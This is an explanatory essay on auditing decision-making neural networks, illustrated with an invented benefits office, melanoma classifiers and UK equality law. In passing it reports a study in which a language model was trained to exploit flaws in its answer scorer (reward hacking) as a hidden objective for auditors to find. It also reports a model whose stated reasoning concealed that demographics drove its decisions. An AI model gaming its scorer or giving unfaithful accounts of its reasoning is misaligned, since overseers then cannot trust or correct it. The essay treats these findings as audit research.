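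Fixing the attention patterns also limits what a graph can explain. A graph might show that the letterhead raised the refusal score, but not why the model drew information from the letterhead.

Lindsey and colleagues also estimate that it takes one to two hours to get the overall picture from a graph, and longer to run the tests that follow. An office with 100,000 claims a year could study only a small sample this way. Researchers are trying to automate the work. *ADAG* (2026) automatically groups and describes a graph's components. A LessWrong post, *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting*, tested another automatic method on two prompts about capitals. Its simplified graphs had a replacement score of 0.53, meaning only about half of the influence on the output passed entirely through the features they included.

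Lindsey and colleagues warn against overstating how ready the method is for safety audits. They think the method would very likely miss important computations, so a search that finds nothing is only modest evidence that a model is safe. An office should be equally cautious about concluding that a network ignores postcode because postcode does not appear in the graph.

### Race, sex and disability inside networks

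Some researchers have used these techniques to find and remove the influence of protected traits on decisions about people. They used language models and invented or adapted applications, so the results do not describe any authority's system.

*On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (Nguyen and Tan, 2025) tested small language models on fictional university applications. Each application included grades, activities, the number of strong recommendation letters and a name that suggested the applicant's race. One model, Gemma 2B, admitted 26 per cent more White than Black applicants. Instructing it not to discriminate raised its bias score from 13.54 to 19.60 on a scale from 0 to 50.

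Nguyen and Tan then used patching to locate race inside the models. They used a program to search for a set of directions where copying the values from one applicant's run into another's would have the same effect as swapping the names. The results matched in 74 to 85 per cent of test pairs. For Gemma, 500 directions in a layer with 2,048 units worked best for reducing bias, so the single direction in the disability claim may be unrealistically simple. Setting the values along these directions to an average across applicants reduced Gemma's bias by 37 to 57 per cent. Directions found for admissions also reduced bias in hiring, but they could fail when the prompt had a different format or stated race explicitly.

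*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports larger reductions in bias in bigger models. Karvonen and Marks changed the names on 111 real IT résumés to suggest a different race or sex. With a simple prompt and a warning against bias, the models treated the groups almost equally. With realistic details added, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent, in favour of Black and female candidates. The models' written explanations did not reveal the cause. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the demographic signal changed, but its reasoning never mentioned race or sex.

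To remove the bias, Karvonen and Marks calculated the average activations for each group and used the difference to find a direction u in every layer. They then moved every activation v to the midpoint b between the groups:

v′ = v − (v · u − b) × u

In the patching example, the northern claim had a value of 3.0 along the direction and the reference claim 2.0, so this method would set both to 2.5. In the hiring tests, the gap fell below 2.5 per cent in every case and usually below 1 per cent. The directions came from simple invented cases, but they also worked on résumés where only a college affiliation suggested race. The models' scores on a general knowledge test fell by between 0.1 and 3.7 percentage points.

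Neutralising the directions the researchers found removed most of the gap, which is good evidence that the traits affected decisions through those directions. The results don't show why Karvonen and Marks' method carried over to new situations so much better than Nguyen and Tan's. One possible reason is that Karvonen and Marks intervened at every word in every layer, whereas Nguyen and Tan chose a particular layer and position. The larger models may also represent race more consistently.

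Disability matters more to a benefits office than race or sex, and the results for it are different. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tests 29 language models on candidates for 177 occupations. Models trained to follow instructions selected disabled candidates 6 per cent less often than otherwise identical candidates without a disability, but selected women 13 per cent more often than men and Black candidates 8 per cent more often than White ones. A comparison of ten of these models with their earlier versions showed that the additional training had more than doubled the penalty for disability.

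For one model, Olmo-3-32B, they also measured layer by layer how the additional training had changed each trait's contribution to the decision. The change was close to zero for all three traits in the early layers. By the last layer, it was +0.267 for sex and +0.440 for race, in favour of hiring women and Black candidates, but −0.083 for disability. These measurements help locate the effect, but they are weaker evidence of a cause than an intervention that removes the penalty.

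### Internal differences without different outcomes

A network may represent people differently and still treat them alike. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (Fuentes and Mueller, 2026) tests whether representations of expertise affect decisions in three small language models. Fuentes and Mueller averaged the activations for statements such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" and subtracted the average for statements by beginners to get a direction for expertise. Moving activations along this direction changed hiring decisions. Gemma-2-2B recommended 49.6 per cent of candidates without intervention, 74.6 per cent when the researchers strengthened the direction, and 24.8 per cent when they reversed it.

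Values along this direction differed between demographic groups, but hiring rates did not differ significantly. Fuentes and Mueller conclude that behavioural tests can miss bias inside a model. One weakness in their evidence is a chart caption that reports no significant differences by gender or race without making clear which measurements it covers. Another is that in Llama-3-8B, rejected candidates often scored higher for expertise than accepted ones, so the direction was probably not that model's main criterion.

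*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) takes a different view of bias. It calls for internal evidence for claims such as the absence of hidden objectives, but considers behavioural tests sufficient for limits on demographic bias. This seems right if the tests cover realistic cases. Karvonen and Marks found the bias in their models by changing the prompt, without inspecting the models' internal computations. If a benefits office found that its network's computations differed between northern and other claimants, it would have reason to run more tests, but the difference would be a decision criterion only if it could change a score.

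### From small classifiers to large language models

For a network with three inputs, internal analysis adds little, because the eight combinations of actual and reference values already show how the score depends on each input. Internal analysis is more useful when the inputs are scans and reports.

A small image classifier has far fewer units than a language model, so the auditor could patch each of them in turn. Olah and colleagues traced by hand how an image classifier recognised cars from windows in the upper part of the picture and wheels in the lower part. But suitable pairs of images are harder to find. An auditor can replace the letterhead on a report and leave the rest alone, but she rarely has two scans of the same spine that differ only in a fracture.

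Researchers have used attribution graphs on more than text models, but the method remains laborious. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied them to Gemma-3-4b, which processes images and text together, and relied on human experts to work out the final path. *DifFRACT* (2026) applied them to an image generator and needed a separate graph for each feature at each position and step, so no single graph explained a whole picture. Neither paper shows how well the method would work on a classifier for spine scans.

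Probes and patching can answer narrow questions about a named property in large language models, but no method yet gives a full account of how a model reached a decision. Seth and Sankarapu report that Google DeepMind has moved from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models to simpler methods, although Anthropic has continued with reverse-engineering. Because they needed access to the weights, Karvonen and Marks could neutralise race and sex only in models whose weights were public. They could only measure outcomes for GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the same limit applies to an office that uses a commercial model through its supplier's interface.

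## Testing whether the analysis finds the true criteria

Suppose an auditor's method highlights the paragraph about mobility in each medical report, and she concludes that the benefits office's network relies on it. A doctor agrees that this is the right paragraph to read, but the doctor's agreement doesn't show that the network uses it. The method might highlight the same paragraph for a network that responds only to the letterhead.

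The auditor therefore needs separate evidence that her method finds the right criterion. As with any verification, this evidence has to come from a test the method could fail. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that the explanation must not be able to influence the test's result.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for making many comparisons at once, so some regions looked significant by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes similar results for deep networks. In one demonstration, researchers ran 300 film reviews through a randomly weighted version of BERT, a language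 model. A probe on the activations could still tell positive from negative reviews better than chance, although the network had learned nothing.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had already proposed two randomisation tests for saliency maps in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained another network on shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95 per cent of them, then compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. A method that produces nearly the same maps for the properly trained network and the randomised one can't be explaining what the network learned.

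Simple gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that drops negative values and gives sharper pictures, failed. Its maps hardly changed when all the weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a network. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. The outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomised many layers, but so many values had switched between positive and negative that the new map no longer correlated with the original, which a check by eye would have missed.

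Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, objected that the choice of images had affected the results. If a picture contains one digit on an empty background, even a random network's map may highlight the digit, because there is nothing else to highlight. They therefore added a shape to some pictures and trained one network to identify the shape and another to identify the digit. Guided Backpropagation and simple gradients then both highlighted the correct object for each network. A method can therefore fail because the test is unsuitable. Yona and Greenfeld also concluded that passing such a test may mean little, since it no longer distinguished between the two methods.

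### How known-answer networks work

Random networks can expose a method that ignores what the network has learned. To find out whether a method names the correct criterion, the auditor needs networks whose criterion she already knows. The benefits office could proceed as follows:

1. Engineers train several known-answer networks on old claims, replacing the officials' decisions with a label that depends on one property. For example, the label might be "refuse" whenever a report has the northern clinic's letterhead.
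2. They train other networks on the same claims with the decisions shuffled at random, so that these networks have no real connection between claims and decisions to learn.
3. The auditor writes down what will count as success before she runs her analysis.
4. The engineers repeat the training with new random seeds, because a single network may happen to suit the method.

The third step is necessary because seven properties and four groups of claims give 28 results, and an auditor who decides which ones matter after seeing them can nearly always find some that support her view.

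Networks trained to use a known criterion can also learn shortcuts. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) describes small networks trained on pictures of digits, where the size of the digit determined the correct answer. All five networks relied on ink colour when it always matched size, but networks relied on size when the two matched at most 90 per cent of the time. An engineer who assumed that the first five networks used size, because size determined the labels, would have checked the analysis against the wrong criterion.

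Planted criteria may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) reports that how well internal methods find a planted behaviour in a language model depends strongly on how researchers trained it in. This was true even though the researchers had tried to train all versions to show the behaviour about equally often. A method that finds planted criteria may therefore miss those a network learned from real case files.

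An auditor can also ask a language model for its rule. *Pando* (2026) tests whether internal methods add anything to the model's answer. It plants a decision rule in several models, then trains some to explain the real rule, some to give a false rule based on entirely different facts, and some to give no explanation. An internal method counts as useful only if it helps to predict decisions in new cases better than the model's earlier decisions and explanations do. An office could use the same standard to judge whether white-box access is worth paying for.

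### A melanoma audit that varied one concept at a time

*Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (Rahman, Islam and colleagues, 2026) applied this procedure to professional criteria, using networks that detect melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs. Dermatologists assess skin lesions with a seven-point checklist: pigment network, blue-whitish veil, vascular structures, pigmentation, streaks, dots and globules, and regression structures (areas where the lesion has faded). The study tested whether an audit could identify which of these features a network responds to.

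Nobody has photographs of the same lesion with and without a blue-whitish veil, so the researchers trained a generator to make them. The generator turns random noise into an image in small steps, guided by seven numbers between 0 and 1, one for each concept. The researchers raised one number from 0 to 1, kept the other six and the starting noise the same, and recorded how the melanoma network's output changed.

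The researchers first had to repair the image generator. About four in five of its images had colours outside the normal range for real photographs, so a network might have reacted to those colours rather than to the concept. The fault came from the starting noise. After they corrected it, 7 to 13 per cent of the images were still outside the range.

They also checked whether each dial changed the concept it was named after. A separate network, trained on dermatologists' labels, measured all seven concepts in the generated images. The dials for pigment network, vascular structures, pigmentation and regression each raised their own concept more than any other dial did. The other three dials did not, so the main results cover only the first four.

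### Why the first test failed

Before running the first test, the researchers wrote its pass rule into their code. They had trained two known-answer networks, one for pigmentation and one for blue-whitish veil. Each learned to distinguish the quarter of images with the highest values for its concept from the quarter with the lowest. For the audit to pass, the matching dial had to have the largest positive and statistically significant effect in at least three of four sets of starting cases, and a network trained on shuffled diagnoses had to respond much less than the melanoma networks.

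The pigmentation and random-label networks met these conditions, but the veil network failed in all four sets, which made the audit invalid under its own rule.

The test probably failed more because of the known-answer network than because of the audit. Blue-whitish veils are rare, and only 41 of 33,126 images had a veil value of 0.5 or more. The top and bottom quarters therefore differed by only 0.33 standard deviations (a measure of the usual spread among images) in veil, but by 1.22 in vascular structures. A network trained to separate the quarters would do so better by learning vascular structures, and the audit did find a strong response to the vascular dial. The veil dial was also one of the three unreliable dials, so the test might have failed even with a better network.

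Concept activation vectors identified "veil" in this network in six of eight settings, enough to pass. But the example images that defined the concept came from the same labels, so they mixed veil with vascular structures in the same way. The method therefore passed with the same error as the answer key, while another method that was probably right had failed because of that error.

### Matched networks and a second set of labels

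For the next test, the researchers paired each image that had a high value for the target concept with one that had a low value and the same diagnosis. The paired images differed by at least 2.14 standard deviations in the target concept and by no more than 0.158 in any of the other six concepts on the checklist. For each of the four target concepts, the researchers trained three networks of one type with different seeds and one network of another type. The audit recovered the target concept in all 16 networks.

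A benefits office could pair northern claims with claims from elsewhere that have the same findings and work history. If every northern claim in its files has weak findings, no such pairs exist, and the office would have to create some by moving letterheads between reports.

The 16 successes were still partly circular, because one labelling network had supplied the concept values both for training the generator and for choosing the pairs. If it had mislabelled dark hairs as pigmentation, the generator would have drawn dark hairs, the known-answer networks would have learned to detect them, and the audit would still have passed. The researchers therefore built new pairs with labels from the second labelling network. The audit recovered the target in all 12 networks for pigment network, vascular structures and pigmentation. For regression, the researchers found only 37 training pairs, fewer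 than the 50 their rule required, so they counted it as not passed.

This reduces the circularity but does not remove it, because both labelling networks had learned from the same expert-labelled images. The 12 successes also do not amount to 12 independent confirmations, because the four networks for each concept share their training pairs.

| Method | Targets found, first labels | Targets found, second labels |
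|---|---|---|
| Audit with the generator | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12 |
| Concept activation vectors, researchers' own version | 11 of 16 | not tested |
| Concept activation vectors, standard software | 0 of 3 | not tested |
| Weighted sum fitted to real images | 16 of 16 | 12 of 12, but circular |

The result for concept activation vectors is less negative than it seems. All four transformer networks and one other network failed. In the final layers of two other network types, the gradient is the same for every image, so the proportion of images with a positive sensitivity can only be 0 or 1. Other layers or versions might work better, and Rahman and colleagues limit their conclusion to the ones they tried.

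The last method in the table predicts a network's output from the concepts measured in real, unaltered photographs and treats the concept with the largest weight as the criterion. It found every target in the test, but for the melanoma networks it ranked vascular structures first, whereas the audit had found the strongest response to pigmentation. The matched images had made the test too easy, because matching removes the correlations between concepts that cause errors in this kind of method. An auditor who tests such a method should therefore also use known-answer networks trained on files with realistic correlations.

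### What random-label networks revealed

The first test had used a single random-label network, whose outputs varied little for any image. This made its response look tiny beside those of the melanoma networks. Once the researchers allowed for the low variation, the network's largest response was 0.47 times the typical one for melanoma networks, above the limit of 0.25 that they had set.

They then trained 17 more networks. In 13 per cent of all the tests on these 18 networks, the network responded positively and significantly to a dial, and four of the 18 would have counted as pigmentation detectors under the rule for known-answer networks. None of the 18 had learned anything about pigmentation or melanoma from its labels. The significance test only checked whether a particular network responded consistently across generated images, and a network can do that for reasons unrelated to its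 task.

A better measure compares the target with its nearest rival and allows for the spread of the outputs:

margin = (effect of the target dial − largest effect of any other dial) / standard deviation of the network's outputs on real images

On this measure, all the known-answer networks for pigment network and vascular structures scored higher than every random-label network, and so did seven of the eight for pigmentation. The regression networks had margins close to zero, although all four had passed the earlier rule. The researchers chose this measure after seeing the results, so it needs a new test.

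### What the audit established about melanoma networks

Turning up the pigmentation dial raised the melanoma output in all 15 networks trained on one image collection and in all six trained on another. The average increase for the 15 was 3.12 before the final conversion to a score, enough to raise a score of 0.20 to 0.85. Relative to the spread of each network's outputs, the response was about four times the average for random-label networks.

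The size of the effect varied between training runs by about as much as the uncertainty calculated for a single network. The regression dial also raised the output of the networks from the first collection, but it clearly did so in only one of the six networks from the second.

The dial changed other things besides pigmentation, so its effect does not show that these networks rely on pigmentation alone. It raised the measured veil by 7.2 standard deviations and pigmentation by only 3.2. In a later calculation, the researchers attributed little of the effect to the veil, and roughly as much to colour as to pigmentation. However, the changes they could measure explained only 10 to 29 per cent of the variation in the outputs.

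Side effects can also hide a criterion. The vascular dial had almost no overall effect on most of the first collection's networks. According to the same calculation, the vascular change itself raised the output, but other changes caused by the dial lowered it. An office that saw only the overall effect might have certified that its network ignored vascular structures.

The generated images were only 128 by 128 pixels and, unlike in an earlier audit, no dermatologist examined them. Only a specialist could confirm that a supposedly atypical vessel looks like one.

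The way the researchers handled their rules is worth copying. They wrote each rule into the code before the run that tested it, and they kept the failed verdict. For the later rules, they also printed a digital fingerprint, a value calculated from the text that reveals any change made afterwards. As they point out, a fingerprint doesn't prove when they wrote the text, and they had not deposited the rules with an outside registry.

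### Passing a control and being right

A method that rejects every random case may still be wrong about the cases it accepts. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) tests this for sparse autoencoders on small language models. The researchers labelled each feature with the word that most often followed when the feature was active. None of the 16 meaningless features they had constructed met their threshold for accepting a label.

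They then removed each strongly labelled feature from the model's activity and checked whether its predictions of that word worsened more than its other predictions. This happened for 45 per cent of the features, compared with 0.5 per cent of control features that were about equally active. The labels were informative, but most did not predict what the feature did. The test may have missed an effect for some of the remaining 55 per cent because another path compensated, as can happen in patching.

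The benefits office should therefore not record a feature's label, such as "northern clinic", as a criterion until an intervention has confirmed it.

### A blind search for a planted objective

Networks whose criteria are already known can also test the people who conduct audits. In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a language model to exploit errors in the program that scored its answers. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing that this was its objective. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only use the model through an interface, without the training data, and did not find it.

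Among other techniques, the successful teams used searches of the training data, sparse autoencoders and prompts designed to provoke the behaviour. The fourth team had neither the weights nor the data, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. The study also covered only one model and four teams. Still, an authority that buys a network should try to secure access to both the weights and the data, because an auditor with neither may be unable to find a criterion that nobody suspects.

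### Making internal analysis auditable

Lan and colleagues want outsiders to be able to check claims about a network's internal computations. They propose an online platform where researchers would publish replications, failed experiments and criticisms that don't fit into papers. Experts would gradually turn the lessons from these into guidelines, and software would trace each claim back to the evidence it depends on. They have not yet shown that enough researchers would take part.

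The worked example is an invented study of a network that reads patients' descriptions and flags possible heart attacks. The study claims that patching identified the components responsible. Auditors specify the exact network version and data, check the altered descriptions, and reproduce the main results. They then notice that the study measured only the probability of the answer "urgent".

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose patching raises the probability of "urgent" from 0.10 to 0.20 and that of "non-urgent" from 0.20 to 0.60, at the expense of other words. The study would report that the component favours "urgent". But the score for "urgent" minus the score for "non-urgent", before conversion to probabilities, falls from −0.69 to −1.10, so the component favours "non-urgent". In the worked example, the auditors reject the central claim even though they could reproduce every number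 behind it.

Lan and colleagues also offer a checklist for claims about a circuit, meaning a small set of internal components that supposedly performs a task. It asks for evidence on these points:

- The circuit is small, can perform the task by itself, and performs it worse if any component is missing.
- Interventions confirm its role, and the result holds on new data and not just on selected examples.
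- The method does not find an equally good circuit in a random network.
- Different random starts lead to the same circuit.
- When two components seem equally dispensable, the researchers have tried removing each of them, because the choice can lead to different circuits.

A language model applied the checklist to a toy account of a circuit in a language model. The account met every requirement except the last two, so another circuit might explain the task just as well. Because the model only read the written account, it could check whether the account mentioned a test, but not whether anyone had run the test properly. An authority could use such a tool to find gaps in a dossier, but would still need a person to repeat some of the experiments.

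### The minimum evidence for a stated criterion

The amount of evidence needed depends on how directly the office changed the property. If it replaces one postcode in a table, repeating the run is enough to confirm the result. Known-answer networks become necessary when the claim depends on a generator, a saliency map or the label of an internal feature. In those cases, an outside auditor should ask for at least the following:

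- **A statement that could be false.** Besides the property, direction and range of cases, it names the exact version of the network.
- **An intervention on that version.** The office reports how far the scores moved, how many decisions changed and what else the intervention altered.
- **Known-answer networks of the same type.** The office trains them on similar files, checks that the target is not mixed up with other properties, and reports failures as well as successes.
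- **Random-label networks.** With 18 of them, even a response larger than all the others could arise by chance with a probability of 1 in 19, or 5.3 per cent. An office that wants to reach the usual 5 per cent needs at least 19.
- **Rules with a reliable date.** An outside body receives them before the test, and the office keeps a record of any rule that failed.
- **Repetition.** For a claim about the present network, the office repeats the analysis with new samples. For a claim that will also cover next year's network, it has to train new ones.

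These demands are inferences from a few experiments, and no court or regulator has adopted them as a standard. An office that cannot meet them can still make a narrower claim, such as "when we replaced the northern letterhead on 500 reports, 60 refusals became grants".

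## Checking the criteria against professional standards and legal principles

Suppose an auditor has shown by intervention that the benefits office's network responds to medical findings, work history and postcode. Medicine and benefits law determine whether it may do so. The office can't compare either directly with a table of scores, so it must first translate its standards into statements about how the network's output must behave.

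### Turning a standard into statements about the output

Most of what a standard demands of an output can be written as a requirement, an exclusion or a statement about weighing.

| Statement | Example for disability claims | What supports it | What refutes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement: the output must respond to X | Stronger evidence of limitation must lower the refusal score | Scores fall when the auditor strengthens the evidence in many files | Files in which stronger evidence has no effect or raises the score |
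| Exclusion: the output must not respond to Y | Postcode must not change the score | A proof, or a test of every possible case | One file in which a new postcode changes the score |
| Weighing: the output must give X and Y their proper weight | The score must balance an old injury against recent work | Agreement with independent assessors, where they agree with each other | A breach of a specific rule about weight |

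A requirement is the easiest to test, as long as the office states a direction and a range. A vague statement such as "the network considers medical evidence" would be true even of a network that responds when the medical score rises from 0.4 to 0.6 but ignores a rise from 0.7 to 0.9.

A single file in which postcode changes the decision is enough to refute the claim that a network excludes postcode, but a thousand files in which it made no difference do not rule out a difference in the next one.

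Weighing can be tested only in part, because standards seldom specify how much an old injury should count. But some rules about weight are specific enough to test. For example, the same evidence should count equally for everyone, and the auditor can check this without knowing the correct weight. The eight combinations of actual and reference values for the disability claim show that the network breaks this rule. With the claimant's work history kept at its actual value, her weak findings raise the score from 0.40 to 0.60 if she has the reference postcode, and from 0.45 to 0.80 if she lives in the north. The same findings therefore count against her almost twice as much if she lives in the north.

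Where the law leaves a criterion's weight to an official's discretion, there may be no correct weight to test against. The office can then check only that someone with the authority to choose the weight did so knowingly.

Part of a professional standard concerns how an assessment is carried out, not its output. A doctor who assesses capacity for work, for example, is expected to examine the patient. A network that processes reports does not do this, so someone else has to do it before the file reaches the network.

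### Skin-cancer networks and the criteria of dermatologists

In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023), DeGrave, Cai and colleagues compared the criteria five networks used to judge whether a skin lesion was malignant with those of dermatologists. Two of the networks were consumer smartphone apps, and the other three came from research or imitated a competition winner. All five are now old, so the results show what can go wrong rather than how today's products behave.

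For each network, the researchers trained a generator that altered a photograph until the network's classification changed, producing a "benign" and a "malignant" version of the same lesion. Two dermatologists compared thousands of these pairs without knowing which version was which, and recorded every difference they could name. They could use their own terms, which allowed them to identify criteria that nobody had listed beforehand.

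The most frequent difference was how dark the lesion was. Like dermatologists, the deep networks generally treated darker pigmentation as a sign of melanoma. One network did the opposite on images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument; it had not been trained on such images. Three of the deep networks also responded to atypical pigment networks, another sign dermatologists use.

But the networks also responded to the skin around the lesion. Skin grooves made two of them more likely to answer "benign", and hair usually had the same effect in dermatoscope images. Pinker images pushed some networks towards "benign" and others towards "malignant". Because a generator's side effects can create or hide an apparent criterion, as Rahman and colleagues found with their own, the researchers confirmed the effect of pinkness without the generator. They shifted the colours of 20,260 photographs,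 and the largest change was a fall of 0.17 in one network's output. Colour balance depends on the lamp and the camera, so responding to it clearly breaches an exclusion that any dermatologist would accept.

The network that agreed best with the dermatologists about which version looked more like melanoma was not the most accurate. It also mistook a harmless lesion for melanoma because the pigment was dark and irregular, but the dermatologists on the team would have ordered a biopsy for the same reason, so this kind of error does not breach the professional standard. Basing an answer on the colour of the lamp does breach it, even when the answer is correct.

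DeGrave and colleagues counted how often the dermatologists noticed a difference, which is only a rough guide to how strongly that difference affects the output. People might not see a subtle change at all, even if it greatly affects the output.

### What surgical ink did to a certified network

Doctors often mark a suspicious lesion with a violet pen before removing it. *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance* (2019) tested how these markings affected a network approved in Europe as a medical device. The researchers photographed 107 harmless moles and 23 melanomas with and without ink, then cropped the images to remove the markings. Specificity is the share of harmless moles that the network classified as harmless. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

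| Photographs | Melanomas found, of 23 | False alarms, of 107 | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without ink | 22 | 17 | 84.1 per cent |
| With ink | 23 | 58 | 45.8 per cent |
| Cropped | 23 | 3 | 97.2 per cent |

The ink alone added 41 false alarms. The researchers suspect that melanomas in the training images had markings more often than harmless moles did. Cropped photographs also gave better results than uncropped ones without ink. This suggests that something else around the lesion had affected the output, although cropping also changes the framing.

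The network was approved with this criterion in place. Anyone who had written down the requirement that ink must not change the output could have shown that the network violated it by drawing on the skin around a few moles. A workaround such as cropping helps only once someone has identified the problem, and Rahman and colleagues cite a study of seven visual artefacts which concluded that current methods do not succeed in removing such biases from skin-lesion networks.

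### Valid criteria that the profession does not use

Ink and lighting are easy to reject as criteria because they have nothing to do with disease. Brown spots on the surrounding skin are harder to judge. According to DeGrave and colleagues, no established guideline lists them as a sign of melanoma, but they may indicate the patient's age or past sun exposure, which is a risk factor. A network that uses them might therefore be detecting something medically relevant.

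An authority that wants to use the network now seems to breach professional standards if it relies on a diagnostic sign that nobody has tested. These standards cover methods as well as criteria, and a competent doctor does not base a diagnosis on an untested sign. One could argue that there is no breach, because the purpose of a diagnostic standard is correct diagnosis, medicine adds new signs all the time, and a rule that excluded every unfamiliar criterion would also rule out discoveries. The breach lies in the lack of testing, though, so good evidence can remedy it.

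A network's use of a sign does not show that it interprets the sign correctly. In the audit, brown spots pushed some networks towards "malignant" and others towards "benign". Unless the networks combined the spots with other information in different ways, some of them must have interpreted the spots wrongly.

A benefits office might meet the same problem if its network learned that claimants whose reports mention a certain combination of painkillers rarely return to work, a pattern no textbook on work capacity mentions. If a follow-up of new claimants confirms the pattern, the combination is evidence of what the office must assess under the statute, so it may well be legally relevant. But if the statute requires an assessment by recognised medical criteria, then however well the combination predicts who returns to work, the office is not allowed to use it until the medical profession recognises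 it.

Until doctors have tested the criterion, the office can prevent it from determining the outcome of a claim. The office could rerun each claim without the mention of the painkillers and, if the outcome changes, send the claim to an official.

### Irrelevant considerations and a score of 0.60

English courts distinguish between considerations that an authority must take into account, those it must ignore, and those it may consider if it thinks fit. The authority normally decides how much weight to give a relevant consideration, as long as the result is not irrational. These categories correspond closely to requirements, exclusions and weighing. To apply these rules to a network, a court would have to accept that an authority takes an input into account when the network's output depends on it. This seems reasonable where the authority adopts the output as its decision, since otherwise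 it could avoid the rules by automating.

Whether postcode is relevant depends on the benefit. It could be relevant to a housing allowance, because rents differ between districts. Suppose entitlement under the disability statute depends only on the claimant's capacity for work, so the office must ignore postcode. The full-size network gives the claimant a score of 0.80 with her own postcode and 0.60 with the reference one. Both scores lead to a refusal. Is the refusal unlawful?

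The office will argue that postcode made no difference to the outcome. In judicial review, an English court must normally refuse a remedy if it is highly likely that the outcome for the claimant would not have been substantially different without the conduct she complains of. The score of 0.60 is good evidence for the office on this point, and would also help it under the French approach to a decision with several grounds.

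But the score measures only what this network would have done with a different postcode. The claimant could say that she is complaining about the use of a network trained to treat northerners more harshly. The comparison would then be with a lawfully trained network, which might have relied more on her work history or treated her findings as less serious. The office would have to train such a network to find out what it would have given her, and different training runs could give different results.

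The size of the score may also have mattered. If officials recheck claims scored between 0.50 and 0.70 but not higher ones, she missed a recheck because of her postcode, even though it did not move her across the threshold.

Discrimination law may also be stricter. English courts have found direct discrimination where race significantly influenced a decision, even if it was not the only or main reason. If the network had taken race as an input and race had raised the score from 0.60 to 0.80, the office could still point to the threshold, but its case would be much weaker.

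This refusal would probably survive if the only complaint were that postcode is irrelevant. An appeal tribunal rehearing the claim would examine the claimant's capacity for work and have little interest in either score. The same network would still decide other claims by postcode. A claimant with the same findings but the reference work history would be granted the claim outside the north, with a score of exactly 0.50, and refused in the north, with a score of 0.70. A court that examined only the first claimant's case might never learn of this.

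### Bridges: a duty to look for bias

A person can sometimes challenge the system instead of a decision. South Wales Police used cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. An officer reviewed any possible match before anyone acted on it. Edward Bridges was not on the watchlist, and the system deleted images like his almost immediately, as Privacy Laws & Business' *Court of Appeal decides partially in favour of Bridges* recounts. He still argued that the police had captured his face unlawfully.

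In *R (Bridges) v CC South Wales & ors* (2020), Bridges won on three of five grounds in the Court of Appeal. The court found that the law left the police too much discretion over whom to look for and where, that their data-protection assessment was deficient, and that they had breached the public sector equality duty. Tomlinson (2020), in *Use of automatic facial recognition technology unlawful*, describes the case as the first successful legal challenge to automatic facial recognition.

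The equality duty obliges British public authorities to have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. The lower court had found no breach because there was no evidence that the software was biased. The Court of Appeal rejected this reasoning because the duty exists to ensure that an authority does not overlook information it ought to have. The duty concerns process, so the police could breach it even if the software was fair. They had never satisfied themselves, directly or through independent verification, that the software did not have an unacceptable bias.

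The police offered three answers, none of which the court accepted:

- **An officer checked every match.** The court replied that people also make mistakes when they identify faces, and that the check did not supply the missing information about the software.
- **An officer had seen no bias in the alerts.** He had reviewed 290 alerts, of which 208 were false. For men, 124 of 188 alerts were false, and for women 84 of 102. He did not know how many men and women had walked past the cameras.
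- **The supplier had balanced its training data.** A manager stated that the data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and many ethnicities, but the company kept the details secret. The court accepted that this might be understandable commercially, but held that it did not allow the police to discharge a duty that they could not delegate.

The officer's figures are not enough to compare the false alert rates for men and women, because they omit how many of each passed by. If, hypothetically, 124,000 men and 84,000 women had passed, the software would have raised one false alert per thousand people in both groups. If only 42,000 women had passed, their rate would have been twice that of men. A benefits office makes the same mistake if it examines only refused claims.

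The manager's statement describes the training data, not the network's behaviour, so even if he had published every detail, it would not have shown whether the software works equally well for men and women. A network trained on equal numbers of both can still make more errors with one group. The police could have tested this without the supplier's secrets by running the software on photographs of known people and comparing the error rates for men and women.

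The equality duty gives an authority a reason to test, because failing to find out whether a system discriminates can be a breach. The Court of Appeal said that the duty requires only reasonable steps, not the impossible. On this reasoning, a benefits office that never compared northern claims with others would struggle to show that it had complied if postcode carries information about ethnic origin, but one that looked carefully and missed an obscure proxy might not. The remedy in Bridges was a declaration that the police had acted unlawfully, which was all the parties considered necessary.

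### Proxies and relevant evidence

Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral criterion puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the authority can't justify it. The office can't avoid this by deleting every input that correlates with a protected characteristic. Work history correlates with sex, because women interrupt their careers more often to care for others, and medical findings correlate with age. If the office removed both, it would have little information left for judging capacity for work.

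The office therefore has to check what each input contributes. If removing postcode narrows the gap between groups without changing accuracy on independently examined claimants, the office has no good reason to keep it. If removing medical findings narrows the gap but makes the scores useless, the office can probably justify keeping them, although it should look for a way of measuring them that disadvantages fewer people.

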